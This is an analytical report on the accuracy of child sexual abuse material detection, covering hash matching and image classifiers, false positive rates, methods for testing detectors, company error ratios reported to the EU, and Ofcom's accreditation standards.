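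Here is what the various rates would mean for the example service, again with a list of 10 million hashes wherever the rate is per comparison:

| Rate | Wrong matches a day |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 images (highest in Scheffler and Mayer) | 10,000 |
| 1 in 10 million images | 1 |
| 3 in 100 million images (Apple's test) | 0.3 |
| PhotoDNA, 1 in 50 billion comparisons | 2,000 |
| PhotoDNA, 1 in 50 billion images | 0.0002 |
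| PhotoDNA on faces, threshold 150 (Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel) | about 5,000 |

The rows can't be used to rank the products, because the tests used different pictures, thresholds and list lengths. NeuralHash's results varied widely between tests. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel, whose results Apple reproduced, found 12 cases in which different faces had exactly the same NeuralHash. They estimate that about 0.55% of face images would collide in a set of 10 million, which is more than 100,000 times Apple's figure. Longer lists explain part of the difference, and faces probably explain much of the rest. If NeuralHash's 96 bits behaved like independent coin tosses, the first collision would be expected after about 280 trillion images, but on faces it came after about 70,000.

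To measure its own error rate, a company has to test the hash with the threshold and list it uses, on images like those its users upload.

### Why correct matches can still be wrong flags

Sexton (2026), chief technology officer of the Internet Watch Foundation, defends hash matching in *Separating fact from fiction*. He writes that if an image's hash is in the database, "we know the content is an image of a child being sexually abused". This is true only if the two images are the same and the entry belongs in the database. The first condition fails when different images have matching hashes (a collision), but the second may well fail more often in practice.

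Suppose the example service makes 24 matches a day, and 1 match in 1,000 involves an innocent picture that somebody listed by mistake. The service would then wrongly flag an image about every six weeks, compared with one collision in 14 years on the per-image reading of the PhotoDNA claim. A better hash wouldn't help, because the software matched the picture correctly. These errors also come in clusters, since one bad entry for a popular picture can flag thousands of people who shared it.

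Differences between national laws also cause wrong flags. A picture that an analyst in one country correctly added to a hash list may be legal where the uploader lives. Sweden told the European Commission that not all the reports it receives reflect crimes under Swedish law.

The meaning of some pictures also depends on context, and a hash carries no information about who holds a picture or why. A photograph of a naked toddler may be lawful in the family's own album. If offenders copy the photograph and trade it with sexual captions, its hash could be added to a list, and the family's original would then match.

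Other matches correctly identify illegal images, but the circumstances call for a different response. Levy and Robinson describe teenagers who willingly exchange explicit pictures of themselves, and people who pass on an abuse video out of disgust or misplaced humour. They think this second group accounts for many of the reports NCMEC receives. It would therefore be a mistake to treat every sender of a matched image as someone with a sexual interest in children.

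### Checking and cleaning the list

The main protection against bad entries is to have several people review each image before its hash is added to the list, as NCMEC does with its three reviews. Some lists are checked less thoroughly than others. NCMEC also hosts schemes through which hotlines and companies share hashes of suspected material. A company that uses another's hashes also inherits its mistakes, and can't find them by examining the hashes alone.

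Apple planned a stricter rule, under which its database would contain only entries that at least two child safety organisations in separate jurisdictions had submitted independently. This would guard against one analyst's mistake and against material that only one country bans. If each organisation mislabelled 1 picture in 1,000 and their mistakes were unrelated, both would mislabel the same picture only once in a million. The real benefit would be smaller, because borderline pictures are difficult for everyone and the organisations would make some of the same mistakes. The rule would also leave out genuine abuse images that only one organisation has found.

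Levy and Robinson propose that child safety organisations around the world maintain one consistent hash list. The list would carry cryptographic guarantees that outsiders could check, and auditors would be able to examine its contents in private. They expect the legal and policy obstacles to be harder than the technical ones.

Companies can keep checking a hash list after they adopt it. Google, Microsoft and LinkedIn told the European Commission that their analysts review the items behind hashes or check the quality of existing hashes. Meta has an alert system that sends high-volume clusters for review, which should help to catch a mislabelled picture that has gone viral. These checks depend on people looking at the matches, so a company that reports every match automatically will learn of a bad entry only when a user appeals or someone who handles the report later complains.

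### What matching cannot find

Deliberate alteration can defeat perceptual hashing, either by hiding a listed image or by making an innocent one match.

The larger gap in hash matching is new material, and how much it matters varies between services. Known images made up about 90% of what Google reported, but in 2023 Yubo suspended 938 accounts in the EU for sharing new CSAM and 2 for sharing known CSAM.

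## Classifying images nobody has seen before

Border officers in the UK can scan a phone for known abuse images in about 15 seconds by comparing its files with a national database of material that police have found. The UK government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), a factsheet on the law that extended these searches, acknowledges that the scan will miss newly made material that is not in the database. A learned classifier might catch such material because it scores what a picture shows and needs no earlier copy.

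### From pixels to a score

Most image classifiers are neural networks. The software shrinks a picture to a fixed size and converts it into a grid of numbers giving each pixel's colour. The network's early layers respond to simple features such as edges and patches of colour, and later layers combine these into larger ones such as faces and limbs. The result is an embedding, a list of perhaps several hundred numbers that summarises the picture. A final layer multiplies each number by a weight, adds the results and converts the total into a score between 0 and 1.

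Developers set the weights by training the network. They run labelled pictures through it, compare each score with the correct label, and adjust the weights slightly to reduce the error. After many rounds, pictures like the positive examples score high and the rest score low.

The chance that a picture scoring 0.9 is CSAM depends on how common CSAM is on the service. Suppose half of the training pictures were CSAM, and so were 90% of the training pictures that scored 0.9. A score of 0.9 then multiplies the odds by 9, from even odds to 9 to 1. On the example service, the starting odds are about 3 in a million, so the same score gives odds of 9 × 0.000003, or about 1 in 37,000. A picture would need a score of about 0.999997 to have an even chance of being CSAM. The scores are therefore more useful for ranking pictures than as probabilities.

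### Combining a nudity detector with an age estimator

Developers who can't obtain abuse images can combine two models that can be trained without them. One detects nudity or sexual activity, and the other estimates whether anyone in the picture is under 18. The software flags the picture if both results are positive.

In *Metadata-Based Detection of Child Sexual Abuse Material*, Pereira, Dodhia and colleagues (2020) listed this old approach among the academic methods of the time. They noted that researchers had worked with either unrealistic images or small collections that hardly represented what circulates online.

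Combining a nudity model with a child detector misses an abuse image if either model fails. *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation* (2025) compared more than 20 ways of detecting children for removing them from image generators' training data. The best method found 94% of the children. If a nudity model caught 95% of abuse images and the child detector caught 94% of those, the combination would catch 89%.

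The two models can also detect different people in the same image. A holiday photograph of a clothed toddler beside a topless adult contains both a child and nudity, so a simple combination of the models would flag it.

Age estimation causes the most trouble for people near 18. The table shows how often an estimator would put people of various ages below two possible cutoffs, assuming it is right on average and its errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of four years. Real estimators may do better or worse.

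| True age | Estimated under 18 | Estimated under 14 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 98% | 84% |
| 14 | 84% | 50% |
| 17 | 60% | 23% |
| 20 | 31% | 7% |
| 25 | 4% | 0.3% |
| 30 | 0.1% | 0.003% |

With the cutoff at 18, the estimator classifies 40% of 17-year-olds as adults and 31% of 20-year-olds as children. Suppose people upload 20,000 lawful sexual images of 20-year-olds to the example service each day. The combined detector would wrongly flag about 6,200 of them, compared with only 30 CSAM images uploaded a day. Lowering the cutoff to 14 would reduce the wrong flags to about 1,300, but the detector would miss more than three quarters of 17-year-olds and half of 14-year-olds.

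A better estimator, with the standard deviation halved to two years, would still produce about 3,200 wrong flags a day from these 20-year-olds alone.

Most methods for detecting minors estimate age from faces, according to *A Manually Annotated Image-Caption Dataset for Detecting Children in the Wild* (2025). The public datasets that researchers use to test these methods contain only images with faces, so a good result on them is little evidence that a method works on images without faces. An image can be illegal even if it doesn't show the child's face.

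### Training on confirmed material

A developer with lawful access to confirmed CSAM can train one network directly on it, alongside innocent images. The network learns whatever separates the two groups, which may include setting and pose as well as age and nudity.

Thorn says it trained its classifier partly on data from the CyberTipline. In November 2024 it released a version with Hive, which sells cloud-based AI. Thorn was already advertising detection of unknown material in 2021, so Kowatek's *Child safety org launches AI model* (2024), a repost of a news story, is wrong to call the 2024 release the first AI technology aimed at exposing unreported CSAM at scale. Google also has a classifier for new material.

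Thorn also adapted its image classifier to video. Thorn's *Technical Innovation* (2025) explains that its software picks out visually distinct scenes, computes a perceptual hash for each and has the classifier score them. Scoring more scenes makes the software more likely to find abuse in a long video, but also more likely to flag an innocent one. With a false positive rate of 0.1% per scene and independent errors, an innocent video with 50 scenes would have about a 5% chance of being wrongly flagged at least once. Scenes from one video tend to look alike, so the real chance is probably lower.

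In 2024 Thorn's customers ran 112.3 billion images and videos through its product Safer and identified about 4.2 million suspected CSAM files, or 37 per million. Thorn reports that in 2025 its classifiers labelled 3.8 million files as suspected new CSAM, and that there were nearly 1.5 million hash matches. The classifiers accounted for about 72% of the total, whereas about 90% of what Google reported was already known. The two figures don't necessarily conflict, because Thorn counts suspected files and Google counted reports it had made.

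These are the vendor's own counts, but they allow a rough calculation. If Safer handled as many files in 2025 as in 2024 and the classifiers scored all of them, they flagged about 34 per million. At that rate the example service would get 340 flags a day, and at most 30 could be right, so precision would be no higher than 9%. If customers ran the classifiers on only some of their files, the classifiers flagged a larger share of the files they scored. Precision would be better on services where CSAM is more common, and Thorn's advertised 99% may be possible on some of them. The company hasn't said how many of the 3.8 million flagged files people confirmed as CSAM.

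A classifier can be useful even at low precision if one correct flag leads to many more abuse images or to a child's rescue. Thorn describes a case at Flickr, the photo-hosting site, where one flag led to 2,000 previously unknown abuse images. Flickr reported them, and police rescued a child from ongoing abuse. Thorn chose this case to promote its product, so we can't tell from it how often a flag leads to such a result.

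### Adapting a general image-text model

General image-text models learn from pictures paired with captions. Training moves a picture's embedding closer to the embedding of its own caption and further from those of other captions. Pictures of similar things end up with similar embeddings, even if their pixels are quite different. OpenAI's CLIP, released in 2021, is the best-known model of this kind.

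Discord's *How We Leverage Machine Learning to Fight Child Sexual Abuse Material* (2023) describes how the chat company's engineers adapted an open-source model that could recognise what images depict. Discord doesn't name the model, but the description fits CLIP. The engineers found that it could measure how similar two images were and gave "promising results" on new abuse material. Discord made the resulting detector open source so that smaller companies could use it.

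Software often measures this similarity by the angle between two embeddings. Suppose each embedding had only two numbers, with a confirmed image at (3, 4) and an upload at (4, 3). Multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results gives 24. Dividing by the product of the two lengths, 5 × 5, gives a similarity of 0.96, where 1 means the same direction. A landscape at (4, −3) would have a similarity of 0 to the confirmed image.

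Perceptual hashes match copies of the same picture, whereas embeddings can match different pictures of the same subject. Embeddings can therefore recognise new material, but they are also less precise. An innocent photograph of a child in a bath may have an embedding close to that of an abuse image taken in a bathroom.

Discord has people review every match from this model. If they confirm that an image is CSAM, the company reports it to NCMEC and the image's hash goes into the PhotoDNA database, so other companies can find copies by hash matching. If a reviewer confirms an image by mistake, other companies could wrongly flag copies of it too, unless someone catches the error before the hash is added.

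### File paths as a fourth signal

A file path consists of a file's name and the folders that contain it. People who collect abuse material often use a distinctive vocabulary, so a classifier can look for it in the path without opening the file. File paths are also legal to store, unlike the images.

Pereira and colleagues trained such classifiers on 1.01 million paths from 55,312 storage systems, supplied by Project VIC International, an organisation that works against child abuse material. They put each system's paths entirely in either the training data or the test data. Otherwise a classifier could have done well just by recognising one person's way of naming folders.

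Their best classifier had 94% recall and 97% accuracy. About 29% of the paths were positive, so these figures imply a false positive rate of roughly 1.8% and a precision of about 96%. But only 33,901 of the 292,552 positive paths were labeled CSAM. Most of the others were labeled "Child Exploitive/Age Difficult", so the 94% recall mainly measures how well the classifier found this broader category.

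The false positive rate was between 0.5% and 1% on innocent paths from other sources. Even at 0.5%, the example service would get 50,000 wrong flags and 28 correct ones a day. Uploads from phones also tend to have automatically generated names, which give a path classifier almost no information. The method is better suited to helping investigators decide which seized drives to examine first.

### Who may hold training and test images

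In most cases, it would be a crime to collect CSAM to test a detector. US federal law prohibits possessing it, and according to Grimm, the sentencing guidelines recommend 27 to 33 months in prison even for a first-time offender with fewer than ten images and no aggravating features. Federal law limits the liability of companies that report such material to the CyberTipline, but a university building a test collection could not safely rely on that protection because it is tied to reporting.

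Researchers can also collect illegal images by accident, so even developers who want only innocent pictures need to check for CSAM. C3P discovered abuse material in the NudeNet image collection, and found more than 250 academic works that had cited or used the collection, or had used a classifier trained on it. In 2023 Stanford researchers found more than a thousand images of child abuse or exploitation in LAION-5B, a much larger collection that developers used to train image generators.

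Section 214 of the UK's Online Safety Act 2023 gives staff and authorised contractors of the regulator Ofcom a legal defence when they need to make illegal images for their online safety work. In Ofcom's *Technology Notices Accreditation Feasibility Study* (2025), the consultancy PUBLIC examined how Ofcom could use this defence to test detectors. PUBLIC expected few organisations to qualify as testing partners, because they would need both legal cover and very secure facilities. The likely candidates were highly secure contractors and public bodies whose duties already include handling such images.

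Before Ofcom can order a company to use a particular detector, someone must accredit the detector against official accuracy standards. PUBLIC considered two ways of doing this. In an audit, assessors examine the documents and evidence the developer supplies. In independent testing, they run the detector on images the developer doesn't control.

| Estimated cost | Audit only | Audit and independent testing |
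|---|---|---|
| First year | £233,000 to £1.8 million | £1.2 million to £9.3 million |
| Each later accreditation year | £146,000 to £628,000 | £340,000 to £1.1 million |

MLex's *UK regulator sets out standards for online child abuse, terrorism detection tools* (2026) reported that Ofcom chose audits instead of mandatory independent testing. This saves money and means fewer people handle illegal images, but assessors then depend on test results from developers who want to pass. The government published its *Minimum standards of accuracy in the detection of terrorism and CSEA content* (2026) in September, and by mid-November Ofcom had not announced any accredited tools.

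The Crime and Policing Act 2026 permits another kind of testing. It criminalises possessing or supplying an image generator optimised to produce abuse images, but lets the government authorise organisations to possess such generators for purposes such as testing what they can do. In *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies*, Hanson (2025) explained that a legal defence would cover offences an authorised person commits in the course of testing. The minister's stated aims were to guard against criminal misuse of AI and make AI systems safer. The defence should therefore help people who check whether a generator can produce abuse images, but neither the letter nor the government's factsheet mentions giving detector developers a collection of real CSAM.

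In the UK, Ofcom's *Statement* (2026) recommends that certain services use technology that can detect previously unidentified abuse images. Murray (2026) laid the new code before Parliament on 16 November (*Updates to Ofcom's Online Safety Codes of Practice*). *UK leaves client-side scanning out of new child safety rules* (Martin, 2026) reports that the rule applies only to large platforms and to content that users share publicly. It would take effect in February 2027 if Parliament approves. Ofcom said it had "a high degree of confidence" only in tools that detect CSAM images, and dropped a plan to require automatic detection of fraud. Its announcement gives no error rates to support that confidence.

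### How well current classifiers perform

To compare two classifiers, a company needs their recall and false positive rates at a stated threshold, and a description of the test images. The developers of the best-known products haven't supplied all of this. Thorn publishes large counts of flagged files but not recall, and Discord gave no performance figures. Yubo's 13% error ratio covers both new images and grooming.

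Some published figures are too vague to use. *STRIKE* (2026), a survey of cybercrime, puts the accuracy of machine-learning detectors at 70% to 85% but doesn't describe a test set. If a detector got 15% of innocent images wrong, the example service would have 1.5 million wrong flags a day. Not every classifier now in use has an error rate that high, because Thorn's flagged only about 0.016% of files in the deployment that Safe Online described. Thorn's figure is better evidence about wrong flags because it comes from real services, but it doesn't measure how much CSAM the classifier missed.

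The gap between Thorn's figure and the German police classifiers' 5% to 7% false positive rate may be due more to thresholds than to model quality, since the police tuned their classifiers to miss as little as possible.

Newer vision-language models can answer written questions about a picture, such as whether it shows a child. *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses* compared this method with searching captions and estimating age from faces. The best method found 94% of the children. The test measured only how well the methods found children, so it doesn't show whether vision-language models are better at recognising abuse. The paper also concludes that the field still lacks good collections of ordinary pictures of children for comparing detectors.

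A vision-language model could still be useful as a second check. Suppose the example service used one to examine the 10,024 images its first detector flags each day, and it dismissed 95% of the innocent images and kept 95% of the CSAM. Reviewers would then see about 500 innocent images and 23 CSAM images, and precision would rise from 0.24% to 4.4%. The real improvement might be smaller, since the second model may well misclassify an innocent image that the first detector misclassified.

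### Adolescents, family photographs and drawings

People often can't tell from a picture whether someone is 17 or 19. In the Project VIC data, the "Child Exploitive/Age Difficult" category had more than seven times as many files as the CSAM category. It covers more than uncertain ages, so its size doesn't show how many files were hard to judge because of age. Identifying the person may be the only reliable way to determine an adolescent's age. If the people who label training images guess wrong, the classifier will learn their mistakes, and a test that uses the same labels will count those mistakes as correct.

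Family photographs are hard to classify without context. *Criminal Liability of Generative Artificial Intelligence Providers* (2026) separates CSAM from a broader category of exploitation material, which can include family snapshots of a small girl in swimwear or trying on her mother's shoes. Such a picture may show no abuse, and whether it is exploitative may depend on who shares it and what they write beside it. SCL's *Ofcom's Proactive Technology Measures*, a legal commentary on Ofcom's plans, argues that automated tools will always lack contextual information because they have access only to the post and perhaps some other data from the platform. A company could give its classifier some of this context, such as captions and account history, but it would have to examine more of its users' private data.

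Medical photographs are even harder to classify, because a parent may need to photograph a child's genitals for a doctor. Companies have reported parents to the authorities over such pictures.

A low overall false positive rate can hide a much higher rate on family photographs. Suppose 1 in 1,000 uploads to the example service is an innocent photograph of an undressed child, and the classifier wrongly flags 5% of these and no other innocent images. It would wrongly flag 500 photographs a day, and most of the people who uploaded them would probably be parents. The false positive rate across the whole service would be only 0.005%. A company that wants to know the risk to families has to measure the rate on family photographs separately.

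Drawings raise both legal and technical problems. UK law covers photographs, images that look like photographs, and "prohibited images" of children, which can include drawings. The US definition of child pornography excludes obvious cartoons, although other laws may still apply to them. A classifier trained on one country's labels may therefore flag drawings that are legal in another. Public test sets for detecting minors mostly leave out drawings, so a classifier's results on photographs are a poor guide to how it will treat drawings.

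### AI-generated and AI-altered images

The Internet Watch Foundation identified 3,443 AI-generated abuse videos in 2025, up from about 13 the year before, according to the UK government. The foundation also found a web page with links to image generators that people had adapted to show 128 different named victims of abuse. Anyone with such a generator can make any number of new pictures that no hash list contains, so companies have to rely more on classifiers as more CSAM is AI-generated.

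A classifier trained on photographs may well flag realistic generated images too, because they share many of the same visible features, so it doesn't necessarily have to distinguish between the two. UK law also treats an image that appears to be a photograph much like a real one. Discord and Thorn both mention AI-generated images as a problem for detection, but neither reports recall for them.

Overall recall can mislead without a separate figure for generated images. Suppose a classifier catches 80% of photographic CSAM and 40% of generated CSAM. If a fifth of the CSAM on a service is generated, overall recall is 72%, which looks acceptable even though the classifier misses most of the generated material. If half is generated, the same classifier's recall falls to 60%. Generators improve quickly, so a test set made in 2024 may poorly represent the images users upload now.

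Whether the child in a flagged image is real matters a great deal. Police may spend time searching for a child who doesn't exist, or dismiss a photograph of a real victim as synthetic. Whether the child is real can also affect whether a crime has occurred. *Operationalizing NCII and CSAM Law in the Age of AI* (2026) notes that US law on abuse material depends on whether images include real or identifiable people. A classifier's score can't establish that, and even a fully generated picture may show a real child's face.

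Altered photographs can also cause errors in hash matching. Someone may take a picture of a clothed child from social media and use AI to make the child appear naked. The hash list won't contain this new picture at first. Once an analyst has added it, the family's innocent original might match. How often this happens would depend on how much of the picture the software altered and how strict the matching threshold is.

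Investigators also need to recognise the generators themselves. Checking what a generator can do usually means having it produce pictures, which here would create more abuse images. *Operationalizing NCII and CSAM Law* describes a method that avoids this by measuring how accurately the suspect generator can reconstruct images of things that an ordinary generator would not be expected to produce. An unusual pattern of errors suggests that someone has specialised the generator for abuse material. This method could spare investigators from seeing new abuse images, but it tests suspicious model files and can't identify pictures that people upload.

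### Hashing and classifiers compared

Most companies that look for new material will want to use both methods, but the flags are not equally easy to check.

A reviewer can check a hash match against the listed picture, if the law allows them to see it, but a classifier's score comes with no known picture for comparison. Thorn has added optional labels that describe suspected files so that reviewers can start with the most severe, but these labels are also predictions and can be wrong.

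Classifiers also intrude more on privacy than hash matching does. With hash matching, a company learns whether a picture is on the list and almost nothing else about it. A classifier analyses what every picture shows, and because it wrongly flags more pictures, reviewers will see more of people's innocent private photographs.

| | Hash matching | Learned classifiers |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Known images and close copies | New images too, but developers often don't publish recall |
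| Errors | Few wrong matches, mostly between similar pictures; a bad list entry affects every copy | More wrong flags, especially for young adults and family photographs |
| Explainability | Points to a specific listed picture | Gives a score, sometimes with predicted labels |
| Review needs | Some companies report matches without review, but someone must still check the list | People should check each flag before the company reports it |
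| Privacy | Reveals little about pictures that don't match | Analyses every picture and exposes more innocent ones to reviewers |

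## Testing a detector whose errors are rare

The example service needs a detector that wrongly flags no more than 2.4 innocent images per million if half of its flags are to be right. Developers publish too little for the service to know whether a product meets that target, so it has to run its own tests. A small test isn't enough to tell a detector that meets the target from one that is much worse. On 5,000 innocent images, a detector at the target rate will almost certainly make no mistakes, but one with ten times the error rate will also make none about nine times out of ten.

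### How many innocent images a test needs

If a detector wrongly flags a share f of innocent images, its chance of scanning n of them without a false alarm is (1 − f)ⁿ. After a clean run, testers usually reject any error rate that would produce such a run less than 5% of the time. Setting (1 − f)ⁿ to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − f) = −3.0, which for small f simplifies to f = 3/n. Statisticians call this 95% confidence limit the rule of three. The limit on PhotoDNA's error rate comes from applying the same rule to 2 billion clean scans.

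| Innocent images tested without a false alarm | Highest plausible false positive rate | Wrong flags a day on the example service |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 30,000 |
| 100,000 | 30 per million | 300 |
| 1.25 million | 2.4 per million | 24 |
| 125 million | 2.4 per 100 million | 0.24 |

A detector that raises no false alarms in a test of 100,000 images could still produce 300 wrong flags a day in use, or more than 12 for every right one. A vendor could nevertheless present that test result as excellent.

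Even 1.25 million images may be too few. If the detector raises one false alarm, the limit rises from 3/n to about 4.7/n, and the tester needs about 2 million images to support the same claim. A detector with a true rate of 0.24 per million, a tenth of the target, would still raise at least one false alarm in about a quarter of tests with 1.25 million images.

To estimate the false positive rate, testers can run the detector on live uploads, have people check only the images it flags, and divide the number of wrong flags by the number of images scanned. CSAM among the scanned images barely affects the result, because it makes up only about four of the 1.25 million images the example service receives in three hours.

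The rule of three also assumes that the trials are independent and that the test images resemble those the detector will process later. Twenty photographs of the same toddler in a paddling pool are closer to one trial than to twenty. Three hours of uploads on a Tuesday morning may contain few holiday photographs and come mostly from a few time zones. A random sample drawn over several weeks, with a limit on images per account, would be better evidence than the same number of consecutive uploads.

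### Why recall is harder to measure

To measure recall, a company has to know how much CSAM its detector missed, but nobody has reviewed the images it didn't flag. At 80% recall, the example service misses 6 CSAM images a day among the almost 10 million it doesn't flag. Reviewers opening unflagged images at random would have to look at about 1.7 million, on average, to find one.

A detector can be highly accurate and still miss most of what it should find. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) examines figures that the eight largest social media platforms in the EU published for the second half of 2025. The figures cover automated moderation of all kinds, not just CSAM. Facebook reported 100% accuracy and 52% recall. YouTube reported 98.9% accuracy for user content, but only 0.15% recall. If YouTube's figures all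 come from the same sample, about 1.1% of the items broke its rules, and software that flagged nothing would also have been 98.9% accurate.

In a seeded test, testers who may lawfully hold confirmed CSAM mix it into the images a detector processes and count how much it flags. If it flags 80 of 100 seeded images, recall is probably between 71% and 87%. If it flags 800 of 1,000, the range narrows to 77% to 82%, so a useful test needs only hundreds of seeded images. If the developer trained the classifier on those images, the test measures memorization rather than the ability to recognize new ones. If they come from old police collections, they may not represent what people upload now, particularly AI-generated images.

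**Sampling below the threshold.** Reviewing unflagged images can show that a threshold is too strict, but it can't show that recall is high. A classifier ranks images, so many of the CSAM images it misses probably score just below the threshold. Suppose reviewers on the example service open the 10,000 highest-scoring unflagged images from one day and find 3 that are CSAM. The detector correctly flagged 24 that day, so its recall was at most 24 out of 27, or 89%. The reviewers then open 100,000 of the remaining images at random and find no CSAM. By the rule of three, the remaining images could still include about 300 that are CSAM, which would put recall as low as 7%. After opening 110,000 images, nearly all private and innocent, the company would know only that its recall was between 7% and 89%.

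A service can estimate a detector's recall from user reports. Suppose users report 50 images in a month that reviewers confirm as CSAM, and a new detector flags 40 of them. That suggests 80% recall. If the detector correctly flags 720 of that month's uploads, the service probably received about 900 CSAM images (720 / 0.8). Ecologists estimate animal populations in a similar way, by catching two samples and counting how many animals appear in both.

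The comparison works best for a detector that the company hasn't yet switched on. Once a detector blocks what it flags, users mostly see and report what it missed, so its recall on reported images will look close to zero. User reports are also a biased sample, because people who trade abuse images privately have little reason to report each other. The estimate therefore mostly describes material that other users came across.

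### Carrying scores from a test set to a service

Classifier scores depend on the test set as well. A score is calibrated if it matches the results, so that 90% of the test images scoring 0.9 really are CSAM. As the example in the previous section showed, a calibrated 0.9 from a half-and-half test set means only about 1 in 37,000 at 3 per million. The general correction is:

odds on the service = odds from the score × (odds before the score on the service / odds before the score in the test set)

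If 11% of the test set were CSAM, the odds that an image was CSAM before it was scored would be about 0.12 instead of 1, and the same score of 0.9 would correspond to a probability of about 1 in 4,600 on the service. A company that doesn't know what share of the test set is CSAM can't make this correction.

| Calibrated score, half-and-half test set | Chance that the image is CSAM at 3 per million |
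|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1 in 37,000 |
| 0.99 | 1 in 3,400 |
| 0.999 | 1 in 335 |
| 0.9999 | 1 in 34 |
| 0.99999 | 23% |
| 0.999999 | 75% |

Only the last two rows would help a reviewer much, and they are the hardest to verify. A score of 0.99999 implies that 1 in 100,000 test images with that score is innocent. To show that the share is no higher, a developer would need 300,000 images with that score, all of them CSAM, and few developers are likely to have that many.

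The correction also assumes that the service differs from the test set only in its proportion of abuse images, and that its innocent images are no harder to classify. It's safer for a company to group the images flagged on its service by score, have people label a random sample from each group, and measure precision directly.

### What companies report as error ratios

The five companies that reported to the European Commission for 2023 and 2024 measured their errors in different ways:

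| Company | 2023 | 2024 | Counted as an error | Divided by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 18 of 1,576 (1.14%) | 10 of 1,834 (0.54%) | Flags that reviewers did not confirm | All flags from hash matching |
| Meta | 11,600 of 3.6 million (0.32%) | 1,800 of 1.5 million (0.12%) | Items restored after an appeal | Items acted on |
| Yubo | 20% | 13% | Suspected grooming cases on which moderators took no action | All suspected grooming cases |
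| LinkedIn | 0 of 0 | 0 of 0 | Account actions reversed | Appeals |
| Microsoft | None | None | Too little data | Too little data |

Google's figures are the most informative for images, because people checked what the software had flagged. The 2024 figure is based on only ten errors, so its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.3% to 1.0%, compared with 0.7% to 1.8% for 2023. If the true error rate hadn't changed, a difference this large would still arise by chance a little under one time in ten, so it's weak evidence that Google's matching improved. The real uncertainty is greater, because one account can contribute many flags.

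Google's ratio gives no information about its classifier. Subtracting the unconfirmed flags leaves 1,558 items in 2023 and 1,824 in 2024, which are exactly the totals of CSAM that Google reported for those years. Either the classifier found nothing on these services or Google left the classifier's results out.

Yubo's *CSAM EU Reporting obligations* (2025) gives the 13% ratio only for text, although the European Commission describes it as covering new CSAM as well as grooming. For images, Yubo uses software that detects nudity, for which it published no error ratio, and a person decides whether the picture is CSAM. Breyer's *Chat control evaluation report* repeats the Commission's mistake by citing 13% to 20% as an error rate for new CSAM. Breyer, a former member of the European Parliament who opposes message scanning, also argues that the software must be even less accurate than the figures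 suggest because they leave out human review. He has this backwards for Google and Yubo, whose ratios describe the software before reviewers corrected it.

LinkedIn's 0% is zero divided by zero. It also doesn't quite fit the European Commission's table of complaints, which lists one from a LinkedIn user in 2024.

#### Why appeals miss most errors

Meta's ratio depends on how many people appeal as well as on how often the company is wrong. These are the appeal counts for users in the EU, from the European Commission's 2023 report and its successor:

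| Company and year | Appeals | Reversed | Share of appeals that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, 2022 | 378 | 0 | 0% |
| Google, 2023 | 297 | 10 | 3.4% |
| Google, 2024 | 216 | 19 | 8.8% |
| Meta, 2022 | 29,000 | 3,700 | 12.8% |
| Meta, 2023 | 254,500 | 11,600 | 4.6% |
| Meta, 2024 | 76,900 | 1,800 | 2.3% |
| Yubo, 2023 | 1,159 | 50 | 4.3% |
| Yubo, 2024 | 31 | 0 | 0% |

Meta's error ratio rose from 0.06% in 2022 to 0.32% in 2023, even though a smaller share of appeals succeeded. It rose because users contested about 7% of the items Meta acted on in 2023, up from 0.4% the year before. At Google, the number of accounts restored on appeal nearly doubled from 2023 to 2024, even though the share of flags that its reviewers rejected halved.

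Many innocent people probably never appeal. They may be ashamed or frightened, or the account may not matter to them. In 2024, users contested about 5% of the items Meta acted on. If Meta had been wrong just as often about the other 95%, its error ratio would have been 2.3%, about twenty times the published one. The true figure is probably lower, since innocent users have more reason to appeal than guilty ones. But it could be higher if Meta's staff rejected valid appeals. The companies didn't explain why they restored items, so some reversals may not have been caused by a detector's mistake.

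Appeals also leave out every error that a reviewer catches before the company acts. In the second half of 2021, people at LinkedIn reviewed 75 files from the EU as potential CSAM and confirmed only 31. Nobody appealed, so LinkedIn's appeal-based error ratio for those months was 0%, although its reviewers had rejected 59% of the files.

None of these ratios is a false positive rate, because none has the number of innocent items scanned as its denominator. LinkedIn's 2021 figures allow a rough estimate. The company processed 8 million images and videos from the EU in that period, so 44 rejected files would be a false positive rate of 5.5 per million, assuming that software flagged all 75 files and that the reviewers were right. At that rate and 80% recall, the example service would have 55 wrong flags a day and a precision of about 30%.

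The European Commission concluded in 2025 that reviewers "overwhelmingly" confirm material that software has flagged as possible CSAM. The image figures behind this conclusion come only from Google's hash matching. LinkedIn's 2021 results, in which 25 of the 31 confirmed files were new material, suggest that the conclusion may not hold for tools that look for new CSAM.

#### The EU's standard form

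Future figures should be easier to compare. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2916* (2024) introduced a standard form on which companies report the share of all flags that reviewers reject, separately for known material, new material and grooming. None of the five companies used it for 2024; they argued that it had arrived too late in the year.

The form's formula understates the error rate when a company reviews only some of its flags. Suppose software raises 1,000 flags, people check 100 of them, and 10 of those are wrong. The formula gives 10 / 1,000, or 1%, but the best estimate is 10 / 100, or 10%. Companies must also enter the number of flags they reviewed, so readers can correct the figure. They must also enter the number of images they processed, which would let readers estimate a false positive rate. The form's section on errors has no field for missed CSAM.

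### What a sound audit would involve

The UK has gone further in specifying what developers should prove. Ofcom's *Accreditation for terrorism/CSEA content detection technology* (2026), a draft of the accuracy standards that the government published in September, defines the false positive rate correctly and requires developers to show that they have tested for it on representative data. Assessors score the quality of this evidence, giving 5 points if it is thorough, 1 if it has notable limitations and 0 if it is missing or misleading. A detector needs 80% of the available points for performance metrics and a smaller share in other categories. The draft sets no maximum false positive rate and no minimum recall, so a detector with a well-documented false positive rate of 0.1% might pass if assessors accept that it suits the services it was built for.

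The draft also requires developers to compare a detector's results with expert human judgement where possible. Assessors can waive this requirement for developers who have no access to the underlying data, and developers of CSAM detectors may well have none. The companies that use the tool would then have to do the human checks. In its response to Ofcom, X similarly asked for continuous evaluation on its own platform instead of on hypothetical services.

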